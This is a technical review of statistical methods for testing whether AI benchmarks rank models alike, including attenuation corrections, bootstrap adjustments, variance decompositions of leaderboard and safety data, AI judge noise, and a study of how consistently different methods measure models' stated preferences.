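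With enough data, different correction methods give similar answers. Li and Ni also correlated the two measures across all 50,000 images, taking each measure from a different training run so that the errors would be unrelated. The observed correlation was 0.64, which their rule corrected to 0.88. The textbook correction gave 0.89 to 0.98, depending on how they assigned the runs.

### Confidence curves and split halves

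To decide whether two benchmarks rank models alike, researchers need a range of plausible values for the true correlation as well as a single estimate. *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error* (Moss, 2019) finds this range by testing every possible value. For each one, the method finds the observed correlation and reliabilities that would produce it and are closest to the estimates. If these are still too far from the estimates, the method rejects the value. A confidence curve plots the results for all values, and readers can take from it an interval at any confidence level.

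Moss applies the method to a study of 488 sixth-graders, in which two self-concept questionnaires correlated at 0.57 and had reliabilities of 0.56 and 0.55. The corrected correlation is 1.03, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1. The widely used Hunter-Schmidt interval, which treats the reliabilities as known exactly, runs from 0.92 to 1. Moss warns that researchers may conclude from an estimate above 1 that two tests measure essentially the same thing, when sampling error explains the estimate equally well.

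In simulations with 50 to 400 people, the 95% Hunter-Schmidt interval contained the true value only 82% of the time on average, and it was least reliable with fewer than 200 people. Moss's intervals contained the true value about 97% of the time, but they can be very wide. With 100 people, an observed correlation of 0.20, and reliabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, the corrected correlation is 0.40 and the interval runs from −0.16 to almost 1. The method also treats the errors in the estimated correlation and the two estimated reliabilities as independent. In a benchmark comparison, all three estimates usually come from the same models, so their errors may be related.

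Researchers can instead split each benchmark in half and use the correlation between the halves as the reliability of a half. For the short benchmarks, this reliability should be about 0.847 for A and 0.429 for B, and a half of A should correlate at about 0.568 with a half of B. The corrected correlation is 0.568 / √(0.847 × 0.429), or 0.94, as before. If questions about the same passage stay in the same half, the method also accounts for clusters without estimating their variance.

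Jerzak and Jessee (2026), in *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors*, developed a version of this method for political surveys, where only one of the two variables needs correcting. They discard any split whose halves have a zero or negative correlation, take the median result over many splits, and resample respondents to measure the uncertainty. In a survey of 3,059 Americans, they used four factual questions to measure political knowledge and related it to a sense of duty to vote. The correction raised the estimated effect from 0.42 to 0.62. A statistical model that estimated everything jointly, which they consider best when feasible, gave 0.67.

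Splitting doesn't remove the instability, because the method still divides by an estimate that may be close to zero. Jerzak and Jessee treat a low correlation between halves as a warning that the items contain little information. They also found that their intervals contained the true value too rarely when there were few items.

### Why resampling items biases the variances

The bootstrap measures uncertainty by resampling the existing dataset many times, with replacement, and repeating the calculation on each new dataset. It suits benchmark data because standard formulas for the uncertainty of variance estimates assume normally distributed scores. Li (2023), in *Which method is optimal for estimating variance components and their variability*, found that on simulated right-or-wrong data, the traditional method misjudged the standard error of the item variance by more than 128%.

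However, drawing items with replacement biases the variance estimates. Brennan (2006), in *Unbiased Estimates of Variance Components with Bootstrap Procedures*, shows that it increases the expected model variance by the remainder variance divided by the number of items, and multiplies the expected item and remainder variances by (items − 1) / items. This happens because the resampling treats the items in the data as the whole universe of items, so a model's universe score becomes its score on those items, and any luck it had on them counts as ability.

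For the short benchmark B, the model variance rises from 0.010 to 0.010 + 0.20 / 30, or 0.0167, and the apparent reliability rises from 0.60 to 0.72. The model variance of A rises from 0.020 to 0.0218. If the two benchmarks have no items in common, the covariance stays at 0.0133 on average, so the corrected correlation in a typical resample is:

0.0133 / √(0.0218 × 0.0167) = 0.70

An interval from naive resampling would center on the uncorrected correlation of 0.70 instead of the corrected 0.94, and could make two nearly equivalent benchmarks look different.

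To remove the bias, Brennan divides the resample's remainder variance by one less than the number of items and subtracts the result from the resample's model variance. For B this gives 0.0167 − 0.193 / 29, which is again 0.010. Resampling models also shrinks the model variances, but it shrinks the covariance by the same factor, so the correlation is unaffected. Brennan gives similar corrections for items nested in clusters. According to the dissertation *Estimating standard errors of estimated variance components in generalizability theory*, bootstrap rules that include such corrections mostly gave adequate standard errors for normal scores and scores with several categories, but some results differed for right-or-wrong data.

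Researchers also have to resample both models and items. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) compares resampling the individual cells of a table with resampling its rows and columns separately. For 50 models and 100 items, with a model variance of 0.02, an item variance of 0.05 and a remainder variance of 0.18, Owen's formulas give the average of all 5,000 cells a true standard error of 3.1 percentage points. Resampling cells estimates this error at 0.7 points, while resampling rows and columns estimates it at 3.2. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the row-and-column method to more than two crossed facets, such as models, items and judges.

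No resampling method is exact for this kind of table. Resampling rows and columns only slightly overstates the uncertainty of an average, but it counts the residual variance three times. That variance is the main source of noise when comparing models, so intervals for a corrected correlation may be noticeably too wide.

### A procedure for comparing two benchmarks

The following procedure combines these methods with safeguards against the dependence problems described earlier.

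1. Define the population of models before looking at the correlation, for example all models that a company might realistically buy. At the same time, decide how high the universe-score correlation must be for the benchmarks to count as ranking models alike.
2. Search both benchmarks for duplicate questions and shared passages, and keep each in only one of them. If AI judges do the grading, have at least two judges grade both benchmarks.
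3. Group related models into families, and group items that share a passage or template into clusters.
4. Run every model on every item at least twice, with the same settings and in separate sessions for A and B. One run is enough for the correction itself, but a second helps in planning a larger study.
5. Average each model's scores within each cluster and treat the cluster averages as items. Estimate the model and remainder variances for each benchmark, and the covariance between them. If either model variance is not clearly above zero, report the observed correlation and stop. If a plot of one set of scores against the other is curved, repeat the analysis on the log-odds scale.
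6. Draw whole families of models with replacement, using the same families for both benchmarks, and separately draw clusters of items for each benchmark. Apply Brennan's adjustment with the number of clusters in place of the number of items, and recalculate the corrected correlation. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval.
7. Simulate data with the same numbers of families and clusters and a known correlation, and check how often the interval contains that correlation. Brennan's formulas assume clusters of equal size and independent models, so they are only approximate for most real benchmarks.

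The results in step 6 should include corrected correlations above 1, because removing them would bias the interval downward. Researchers should also report how many resamples gave a zero or negative model variance. If more than a few percent did, the data are too weak to judge whether the two benchmarks measure the same capability.

Stanford AIMS Lab suggests including another source of variance, such as an interaction between models and judges, if it changes the conclusion, for instance by lowering a reliability from 0.9 to 0.6. Statistical significance alone is not enough, because each added source also makes the estimates less precise.

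### Same ranking, different ranking or cannot tell

The threshold in step 1 should depend on how many ranking reversals are acceptable. If universe scores are normally distributed, the two benchmarks rank about 14% of model pairs in opposite orders at a correlation of 0.90, about 10% at 0.95, and about 4.5% at 0.99. Choosing between closely matched leading models requires a higher threshold than separating strong models from weak ones.

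The data support "same ranking" if the whole interval is above the threshold and "different ranking" if the whole interval is below it. If the interval includes the threshold, the data are inconclusive.

The table below applies a threshold of 0.90 to the earlier examples, with either 200 independent models or 200 related models that carry as much information as 24 independent ones. The intervals treat the reliabilities as known to keep the arithmetic simple, so the intervals for the short benchmarks are probably too narrow.

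| Benchmarks | Corrected correlation | 200 independent models | Equivalent of 24 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (100 and 30 items) | 0.94 | 0.84 to 1.02: cannot tell | 0.55 to 1.16: cannot tell |
| The same pair with 1,000 items each | 0.94 | 0.92 to 0.96: same ranking | 0.85 to 0.98: cannot tell |
| The other pair, with 1,000 items each | 0.71 | 0.63 to 0.77: different ranking | 0.42 to 0.87: different ranking |

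Failing to reject a correlation of 1 doesn't show that two benchmarks are equivalent, because having fewer models or noisier items widens the interval and makes 1 harder to reject. For the short benchmarks with the equivalent of 24 models, the interval includes 1, but it also includes 0.60, at which the two benchmarks would rank 30% of pairs of models in opposite orders.

Conversely, with enough data, a study can reject a correlation of 1 even when the benchmarks are interchangeable in practice. The interval from 0.92 to 0.96 excludes a perfect correlation between the universe scores, but the whole interval is above the chosen threshold.

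When the data are inconclusive, the table can also help in deciding what to collect next. With 200 independent models, lengthening the short benchmarks was enough to reach a conclusion. With the equivalent of 24 independent models, the results were still inconclusive even at 1,000 items per benchmark, so the next step would be to add new model families.

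## Variance measured on leaderboards and evaluation suites

Four studies from 2026 applied generalizability theory to large sets of AI evaluation results. To find out whether two benchmarks rank models alike, a study would ideally estimate both model-by-item variance, which averages out on longer tests, and model-by-benchmark variance, which does not. None of the four studies estimates both from the same answers.

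*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analyzes more than 4,000 submissions to a public leaderboard. It is separate from the work on agent leaderboards by Hardy, Azam and colleagues. *Safety Under Scaffolding* covers models that answered safety questions either directly or inside a scaffold, which is software that calls a model several times or splits up its task. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines the effects of prompts, judges and settings. *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) compares five methods of asking models about their preferences.

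| Study | Models | Conditions that varied | Model-by-benchmark variance | Model-by-item variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardy and colleagues | 4,281 submissions | 6 benchmarks | Partly mixed with the residual | Not estimated |
| *Safety Under Scaffolding* | 5 | 4 benchmarks, 4 setups | Estimated | Not estimated |
| Messing, safety data | 4 | 141 prompt-answer pairs, 5 grading prompts, 3 temperatures, 3 judges, 8 runs | Not estimated | Not estimated |
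| Messing, MMLU data | 3 | 200 questions, several prompts | Not estimated | Estimated |
| Hung | 5 | 5 methods, 15 outcomes, 5 runs | Estimated, with methods in place of benchmarks | Not applicable |

### Score variance on the Open LLM Leaderboard

The Open LLM Leaderboard, run by the company Hugging Face, tested openly available models on six benchmarks. Three of them, MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard and the hardest problems from MATH, were mentioned earlier. The others are GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions written by experts; IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions; and MuSR, which tests reasoning that combines many pieces of information. The data end on March 13, 2025.

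Each observation in the variance analysis is one submission's score on one benchmark. The analysis therefore has no model-by-item term, and any item noise is part of the other components. Submissions also have no individual effects. Hardy and colleagues instead grouped them by three labels:

- Architecture is the family and generation of the base model.
- Contributor is the account that uploaded the submission, combined with whether the model and its base model are still available.
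- Deployment covers the type of training, numerical precision, merging, and whether the test used a chat template, which formats the prompt as a conversation.

They then estimated a variance for each label, for the benchmarks, and for the combinations of these four facets:

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | 0.431 |
| Contributor | 0.086 |
| Architecture | 0.042 |
| Deployment | 0.019 |
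| Combinations of contributor, architecture and deployment | 0.125 |
| Combinations that include benchmark | 0.148 |
| Residual | 0.150 |

Benchmarks account for the largest share of the variance, but this share only reflects that some benchmarks are harder than others. It cannot change a ranking if every submission is scored on all six.

Contributors account for twice as much of the variance as architectures do. Contributors differ in training data, computing budgets and tuning methods, which the leaderboard doesn't record. Hardy and colleagues point out that these differences are noise only for someone comparing architectures. In a comparison of benchmarks, they are real differences between submissions.

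Contributor variance exceeded architecture variance under three ways of grouping the submissions, from fine to coarse, but the sizes of these variances are less certain. A Bayesian version of the analysis gave 95% intervals of 0.03 to 0.13 for contributor and 0.02 to 0.10 for architecture. The interval for benchmark was wider, at 0.25 to 0.79, as expected with only six benchmarks.

### The correlation implied by the variance shares

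The paper does not convert these shares into a correlation between benchmarks, but the formula for items nested in benchmarks allows a rough calculation. The components that do not involve benchmark add up to 0.272 and represent strengths and weaknesses that carry over from one benchmark to another. The interactions with benchmark add up to 0.148 and represent those that do not carry over.

The residual of 0.150 could belong with either group. Two submissions can have the same architecture, contributor and deployment labels and still differ in overall ability. Because submissions have no individual effects, the analysis puts that difference in the residual. The residual also contains strengths of individual submissions on particular benchmarks. The two extreme assumptions give:

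- if the whole residual is general strength: (0.272 + 0.150) / 0.570 = 0.74
- if none of it is: 0.272 / 0.570 = 0.48

A typical correlation between two of the six benchmarks would therefore be between 0.48 and 0.74. If the six count as a sample from a larger set of benchmarks, the same variance shares imply a generalizability coefficient of 0.85 to 0.94 for a submission's average score over all six.

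Item noise probably explains little of the gap between these correlations and 1. The benchmarks have between 531 and 11,864 items. If answers were independent, the variance from item noise in a submission's score would average about 2 squared percentage points, or somewhat more after the leaderboard's adjustment for guessing. The residual variance is 52 squared percentage points. Clustered questions would increase the noise variance, but they would have to increase it more than tenfold to account for the residual. Longer versions of these benchmarks would therefore probably not agree much more closely.

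However, the implied correlations may also be too low because the nested formula counts unequal spread as interaction, and the benchmarks differ greatly in difficulty, with average item scores from 12% on MATH to 49% on BIG-Bench Hard. The range is also for the average over 15 pairs of benchmarks, and some pairs may agree much more closely than others.

Model size accounts for part of the variance in both groups of components. When Hardy and colleagues added the number of parameters to the analysis, the residual variance fell from 52 to 33. They estimate that size is linked to about 40% of all the variation in scores, a figure that includes large differences in how much size helps. The standard deviation of the size effect across benchmarks, contributors and other conditions was 94% of its average. Benchmarks were the largest single source of variance in the effect, at 30%, and these differences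 contribute to the unequal spread between benchmarks.

### One general factor and six specific ones

Hardy and colleagues also used factor models to analyze the answers to individual items. A factor is an unobserved dimension on which language models differ, such as an ability, and a factor model predicts which items should correlate because they depend on the same factor. To compare six factor structures, the researchers repeatedly drew a small random set of items from each benchmark, fitted every structure to it, and combined the results so that no conclusion would depend on one selection of items.

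The table gives two measures of success, fit and prediction. Fit is the comparative fit index, which measures how much better a structure reproduces the correlations among items than a model with no correlations. A value of 1 is perfect. Prediction is measured on answers that were not used to fit the structure. It is the chance that the structure assigns a higher probability to a randomly chosen correct answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5.

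| Structure | Assumption | Fit | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | One ability per benchmark, all unrelated | 0.34 | 0.95 |
| Single factor | One ability for all items | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Hierarchical | One ability per benchmark, each depending on a general ability | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Correlated | One ability per benchmark, free to correlate | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Bifactor | A general ability plus an unrelated specific ability for each benchmark | 0.84 | 0.95 |
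| Correlated bifactor | The same, but specific abilities can correlate | 0.89 | 0.77 |

The independent structure matches the usual practice of reporting each benchmark as a separate ability. It predicts answers as well as any other structure, because a model's score on some MATH problems predicts its success on others. But it fits the correlations very badly, because it assumes that a model's ability on MATH is unrelated to its ability on GPQA. Accurate prediction within each benchmark is therefore not evidence that the benchmarks measure separate abilities.

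Hardy and colleagues prefer the bifactor structure, which does well on both fit and prediction. Its general factor accounts for much of the correlation among the six benchmarks and rises steeply with model size. The correlated bifactor structure fits better but predicts worse, which suggests that it is partly fitting noise. None of the structures reaches a fit of 0.95, the conventional threshold for a good fit, although the researchers caution that such cutoffs come from much smaller datasets.

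They then shuffled the items among the benchmarks and refitted the structures. If the benchmarks measured distinct abilities, shuffling should make the fit much worse. The independent structure's fit fell by 0.23, but the bifactor structure's fell by only 0.05. Once the model includes a general factor, knowing which benchmark an item came from improves the fit fairly little.

The benchmark-specific factors also varied in reliability. In test data, the typical reliability was 0.68 for the IFEval factor and 0.62 for the MATH factor, but only 0.25 to 0.29 for the MMLU-Pro, BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA and MuSR factors. The general factor reached 0.85. IFEval and MATH thus seem to measure something distinct from general ability, while the evidence that the other four benchmarks do so is weaker. Larger samples of items might have measured those four factors better.

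Finding a general factor is also easier than interpreting it. Bifactor models of human test data tend to exaggerate the general factor because it absorbs associations that have other causes, and Hardy and colleagues say that nobody has studied whether this happens with language models. The factor describes what the items have in common in this set of models, which could reflect a single capability or several that developers have improved together.

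Ranking submissions on the general factor instead of the leaderboard average gave a similar order overall, with a Spearman correlation of 0.86. About 90% of the submissions in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of those in the top 1% did. The researchers attribute this to noise in the leaderboard, but some of the change may occur because the leaderboard average counts special skill at mathematics or following instructions, which the general factor leaves out.

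### Dependence that no structure explained

The researchers also tested the factor models for local dependence by estimating how much association remained between each pair of items after accounting for the factors. Under all six structures, some pairs had remaining associations that were too consistent across item samples to be due to chance. The structures generally underestimated how strongly items from different benchmarks were related.

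The statistics show which items have unexplained associations, but not what causes them. Near-duplicate questions could be responsible, as could an unmeasured trait of the models. Hardy and colleagues give the example of how well a model keeps to the required answer format. If some models lose points for formatting on two benchmarks, the affected items will be related even though they test different abilities.

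The associations across benchmarks are a concrete reason to doubt the independence that the attenuation formula assumes, even when two benchmarks share no questions.

### Opposite associations with instruction tuning

The clearest exception to the general pattern was the relation between IFEval and MuSR. The factor structures overestimated how closely the two benchmarks' items were related, by more than for any other pair.

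A further analysis related each factor to the models' size and training. Instruction tuning, which the leaderboard records as the use of a chat template, had an association of +1.82 with the IFEval factor and −1.03 with the MuSR factor. Five other labels, including model merging and continued pretraining, had negative associations with the IFEval factor and positive ones with the MuSR factor. On a stability index from 0 to 1, the instruction-tuning estimate scored 0.99 for IFEval and 0.47 for MuSR, so the association with MuSR is much less certain.

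Hardy and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions may slightly impair the flexible reasoning that MuSR requires. Their data are observational, and a chat template both indicates how a model was trained and changes the prompt, so the test format could also be responsible. The associations concern what remains after removing general ability, so a tuned model could still score well on both benchmarks.

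Whatever the cause, the correlation between IFEval and MuSR will depend on the mix of models in the sample. Including both tuned and untuned models will lower it, because tuning has opposite associations with the two scores. Among models with similar tuning, the general factor will have more influence, and the benchmarks will appear more alike.

Size had an association of +1.05 with the general factor, with a stability of 0.97, and +0.52 with the MMLU-Pro factor. Its associations with the factors for the other five benchmarks were between −0.08 and +0.13. The paper's text describes a small negative relation between size and the MuSR factor, but its table gives +0.04 with a stability of 0.07, so there is no clear relation. Most of the benefit of size therefore seems to come through what the benchmarks share. Other researchers have studied correlations on the same leaderboard, including in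 *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), which covers 4,395 models.

### Safety benchmarks in four setups

*Safety Under Scaffolding* covers far fewer models than the leaderboard study but has a more balanced design. Six models from February 2026 answered the same questions on four safety benchmarks, which measured social bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's stated opinion) and whether the model refused the right requests. Each model answered directly and through three scaffolds, for a total of 60,112 scored answers. One scaffold let the model use simple tools, one added a critic that reviewed the answer, and one split the question into parts.

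The study excluded Gemini 3 Pro from the generalizability analysis because it had no valid sycophancy results. The other five models, each tested on four benchmarks in four setups, gave 80 average safety rates. This design separates the variance due to model, benchmark, setup and their two-way interactions. It cannot separate the three-way interaction from the remaining noise, and it has no model-by-item term because it uses averages.

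Model-by-benchmark interaction made up 58.8% of the random variance. This percentage appears to cover only the variance that involves models, because the benchmarks' average scores differed by much more. With at least 500 items per benchmark, item noise is unlikely to explain much of the interaction, so the models really ranked differently on different kinds of safety question.

The generalizability coefficient for a model's average over all four benchmarks and setups was 0.25, with the 95% interval from 0 to 0.88 mentioned earlier. If nearly all the error comes from the benchmarks, the Spearman-Brown formula can be run backward to estimate the correlation between two single benchmarks:

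0.25 / (4 − 3 × 0.25) = 0.08

The same calculation turns the interval into a range from 0 to 0.64. Five models are too few to tell whether the benchmarks are almost unrelated or fairly closely related.

The estimate is also sensitive to the data. The coefficient rose to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark. It was 0.37 with a method that could include Gemini 3 Pro despite its missing results, and 0 with the data before exclusions. The intervals for all these versions started at 0 and ended between 0.75 and 0.89. Even with 12 benchmarks and 8 setups, the study's projected coefficient rises only to 0.51.

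These benchmarks were designed to measure different properties, so a low correlation between them is not a flaw, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to combine them into one safety score. The study concludes that its data do not support using such a score to decide whether to deploy a model.

The safety study's 0.08 and the Open LLM Leaderboard's range of 0.48 to 0.74 come from different sets of models. The leaderboard includes thousands of models of very different sizes, which increases the general variance and therefore the correlation, while the safety study compares a few leading models. A fair test of whether safety benchmarks have less in common than capability benchmarks would need the same models on both kinds of benchmark.

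The study also shows that a source's share of the variance depends on whether the analysis uses individual answers or average scores. In a separate analysis of individual answers, the model-by-benchmark interaction accounted for only 1.9% of the variance. Most of the rest, 77.6%, was variation among answers by the same model to the same benchmark in the same setup. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes nearly all of that variation, so an interaction that looks negligible in individual answers can dominate the comparison of average scores.

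### Judges, prompts and questions

Messing studied AI judges using AILuminate, a benchmark of responses to hazardous requests. Four models each answered 36 prompts, and removing three refusals left 141 prompt-answer pairs. Three judges decided whether each answer was safe, repeating the decision eight times for every combination of five wordings of the grading instructions and three temperatures, which produced 50,760 judgments.

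The interaction between judges and items was the largest component, at 43.9% of the variance. The judges mostly agreed about how often answers were safe but disagreed about which answers were safe. The wording of the instructions and the temperature each contributed less than 5%. The figure for wording is probably a minimum, because an AI model wrote the alternative versions as close paraphrases, and instructions written by different researchers would vary more.

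The interaction was one of the two largest variance components whichever judge Messing removed, so the result does not depend on one unusual judge. The interaction's share of the variance was 60.6% with three leading commercial models as judges and 28.3% with three open-weight ones. It also changed with the scale, from the original 44% to 87% on the log-odds scale, because 94% of the verdicts were "safe".

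This design cannot measure whether a judge favors certain models, the judge effect that matters most when comparing benchmarks. Each item pairs a prompt with one model's answer, so differences between items include differences between models. Messing acknowledges that the analysis does not cover interactions between the tested model and the judge.

Anand's broader criticism is that studies that treat items as the objects of measurement show how consistent the labels are, but not how well a benchmark distinguishes models. In Anand's own design, several judges grade repeatedly, which makes it possible to separate eight variance components, including a judge's preference for a system. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (Hardy and Kim, 2026) also treats the rated material as the object of measurement, with AI models and prompts as the facets, so its results are also about ratings.

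Messing's second analysis comes closer to a comparison of models. Three models answered questions from a pool of 200 MMLU items under several prompts. This design can estimate the model-by-item interaction, which here represents gaps in a model's knowledge. Differences between items accounted for 43.4% of the variance and prompt wording for only 0.5%. The usual standard error, computed from a single prompt, was still 57% too small because it left out the variation between prompts and models.

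Dividing a fixed budget among questions, prompts and repetitions according to these variances halved the error in the estimated scores compared with using one prompt. The best use of the money was to add questions until the pool ran out, then add prompts. For the safety benchmark, using three judges and three prompts reduced the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running the full design reduced it by only another 3%, at 120 times the cost.

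Developers can also exploit this kind of noise. If they test a model in several configurations and publish only the best result, chance error inflates the published score. In a simulation based on judgments of political ideology, choosing the best of 10 configurations raised a score by 0.26 on a scale from 1 to 5. Averaging over three judges and five prompts reduced that gain by 46%. Messing cites evidence that Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena before the model's release and published only the highest-scoring one.

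Such selection breaks the assumption that errors average to zero. A developer who picks the best variant on one benchmark will inflate the model's score on that benchmark but not necessarily on others, so the model will look specially suited to it. In a variance analysis of leaderboard scores, this inflation would count as model-by-benchmark interaction.

### Five methods of measuring one set of preferences

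Research on AI welfare often relies on asking models what they prefer, and published studies using different methods have reached conflicting results. Hung ran an unusually direct test of whether different instruments measure the same thing, holding the topics and models constant and changing only the method.

The topics were 15 outcomes, such as being shut down, losing memory between conversations or remaining under human oversight. Models chose between two outcomes in one method and predicted such a choice in another. Two methods offered points for accepting an outcome at increasing intensity, described either in numbers or in words, and recorded the intensity at which the model stopped accepting. In the last method, models gave an exchange rate between outcomes. Eight models went through all five methods five times.

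Hung excluded three models, Claude, Hermes and Llama, because they gave too many answers that could not be scored and the analysis needed a complete table. The results therefore apply to the remaining five models. They concern each model's profile, meaning how it orders the 15 outcomes, because Hung had to put the scores from each method on a common scale, which removed overall differences between models.

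The part of a model's distinctive profile that stayed the same across methods had a variance of 0.028. The part that changed with the method had a variance of 0.196, or 87.6% of the two combined. With unlimited repetitions, the expected correlation between two methods' measurements of a model's distinctive profile would be 0.028 / (0.028 + 0.196), or about 0.12.

Some of this apparent disagreement could come from the methods' unequal precision. To check, Hung simulated 200 studies in which every method measured the same preferences. The share that seemed to change with the method averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%. In the real data, it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one method, any one model, or four outcomes that did not suit one of the methods. Imprecision alone is therefore not a good explanation.

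The generalizability coefficient for a profile was 0.35 with five methods and five repetitions. Doubling the repetitions would raise it only to 0.38, while doubling the methods would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would require about 38 methods, assuming the new ones differed from one another as much as the existing five.

The coefficient varied widely between topics. For human oversight, it was 0.89, so the methods largely agreed about which models were more willing to accept oversight. For four outcomes, including the deletion of a model's weights and the loss of its memory, the estimated model variance was negative and Hung set it to zero. These methods could not distinguish the models' preferences about those outcomes, though the preferences may still have differed.

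The methods agreed when they had similar formats. Averaged over the models, the outcome orderings from direct and predicted choices correlated at 0.99, and those from the two points-based methods correlated at 0.86. Direct choices correlated with the two points-based methods at 0.01 and −0.29. The negative value might come from a scoring error, since Hung had to write part of the wording for that method and could not fully rule out a reversed scale. But the main result held when any single method was removed. If the study had used only the two choice methods, their correlation of 0.99 would have looked like strong evidence that both measured a stable preference.

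## Correlations and shared-trait tests across many benchmarks

Most researchers who compare AI benchmarks correlate the scores without splitting their variance into parts. Their studies cover far more benchmarks than the variance studies do, but they rarely estimate how much of each score is item noise.

Several of these studies appeared in earlier sections. Two others come from the research organizations Epoch AI and Ai2. Epoch AI correlates the benchmark results in its public database. Ai2's *BenchMIRT* (2026) is a statistical model of answers to individual questions. The table lists what each study shows about item noise.

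| Study | Models | Scores compared | Information about item noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desai and colleagues | 53 | 48 benchmarks | Up to 1,000 items each, no reliabilities |
| *BenchScope* | 4,576, and a subset of 188 | 6 leaderboard benchmarks | Reliability check on a separate coding benchmark only |
| Epoch AI | At least 5 per pair | 15 benchmarks | None |
| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 4,395 | 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard | 146 to 750 questions per part, no reliabilities |
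| Qian and colleagues | 11 | 15 benchmarks | Agreement between resampled versions, not used as a correction |
| Ai2 | 100 | 16 benchmarks | Uses individual answers, but reports uncorrected correlations |

### One shared trait or two

Desai and colleagues collected 56 benchmarks and dropped eight, four because the leading models scored too close together and four because the scores depended on answer format. They grouped the rest by the concept each is meant to measure. For the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, they also tested whether explaining the scores on a pair of benchmarks takes one trait or two.

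The test uses the simplest form of item response theory, in which the log-odds of a correct answer are the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers cut the longer one to the length of the shorter, pooled the answers and hid 20% of them. They fitted the remaining answers twice, once with a single ability per model and once with a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, and used each fit to predict the hidden answers. They scored the predictions as Hardy and colleagues did, by how often a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability than a wrong one. The gain is how much this figure rises with separate abilities.

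| Pairs of benchmarks | Average gain from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

This test handles item noise better than a raw correlation does. If two benchmarks depend on the same ability, estimating it separately from each one should give predictions that are no better, and may be slightly worse, because each estimate uses only half the answers. A gain of 0.011 cannot be converted into a correlation, because both versions also use item difficulty, which accounts for much of their predictive success, so the gains are useful only in comparison with one another.

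Desai and colleagues conclude that the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks do not measure distinguishable concepts. The gain for mixed pairs is 0.011, close to the midpoint of the gains within the two groups (0.009), so the labels add little. However, knowledge benchmarks are nearly interchangeable, while reasoning benchmarks, which range from school mathematics to matching database entries, differ more from one another than from knowledge tests.

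The answer format may also have made reasoning look more like knowledge. The researchers initially limited multiple-choice answers to five tokens (short pieces of text) and told models to answer law-school reasoning questions with only a letter, so models that needed to write out their working could not.

Refusal and over-refusal are much easier to tell apart. Refusal benchmarks reward models for declining harmful requests, and over-refusal benchmarks reward them for answering harmless requests that sound dangerous. The gain of 0.062 is four times the midpoint of the gains within the two groups, and the average correlation between their rankings of models is −0.42.

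Part of that gain may come from the direction of the scores. In this test, a single trait can only raise a model's chances on both benchmarks, so it cannot represent general caution that helps on one and hurts on the other. Desai and colleagues describe reversing the scores of privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks for this reason, but do not mention reversing those of over-refusal benchmarks. If they left the over-refusal scores unreversed, a single caution trait could produce a large gain.

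An AI judge could also create a negative correlation. If a judge treats one model's hedged answers as refusals, that model scores better on refusal and worse on over-refusal. The researchers regraded four sets of questions with a different judge, and the correlation moved only from −0.42 to −0.48, so the result does not depend on one judge's grading.

The narrow confidence intervals on these gains (0.060 to 0.064 for refusal and over-refusal) reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of items. With 53 models, the choice of models probably adds more. The test also assumes that each benchmark measures a single ability. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, caution that AI benchmark data often departs from the human testing conditions that standard estimation methods assume.

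### Concept and score format

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a way to separate what a test measures from how it measures it. In their multitrait-multimethod matrix, researchers measure every concept with every method. Two measures of the same concept that use different methods should agree, and they should agree more than two measures of different concepts that use the same method.

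Existing benchmarks do not form such a complete design, so Desai and colleagues approximated one with the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They used a regression to predict the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the pair shared a concept and whether it shared a score format. The formats were multiple choice, exact match to a short answer, and free response graded by an AI judge. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared concept. When they grouped the formats into just two categories, judge-graded and all others, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and the concept coefficient fell to −0.058.

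The second pair of figures is weak evidence that judges cause agreement. Every judge-graded benchmark in this analysis tests refusal, and all but one of the refusal benchmarks use a judge, so sharing a judge is almost the same as both testing refusal. Reasoning and comprehension benchmarks count as having the same format but different concepts, and they correlate well because capability benchmarks generally do. The regression could give these coefficients even if judges had no effect on the rankings.

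Among these benchmarks, only the multiple-choice refusal test separates the effect of a test's format from that of the concept it measures, and it ranked models much as other multiple-choice tests did. The comparison is imperfect because choosing an option and declining a request may be different behaviors.

The bias benchmarks allow a clearer comparison because several of them score gender and race bias separately. If the scores measured gender bias and racial bias, the gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one benchmark. Desai and colleagues found the opposite. The average correlation was 0.72 higher between scores for different targets on the same benchmark than between scores for the same target on different benchmarks.

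### A bias benchmark that tracks reasoning

BBQ is a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model must choose who is strong. The correct choice is that the question cannot be answered. A model might choose John because it is biased or because it reasons badly.

Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher, with a 95% interval from 0.07 to 0.23. As a check, they applied the same test to OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark. It correlated much more strongly with other over-refusal tests than with any capability group, as expected from its label.

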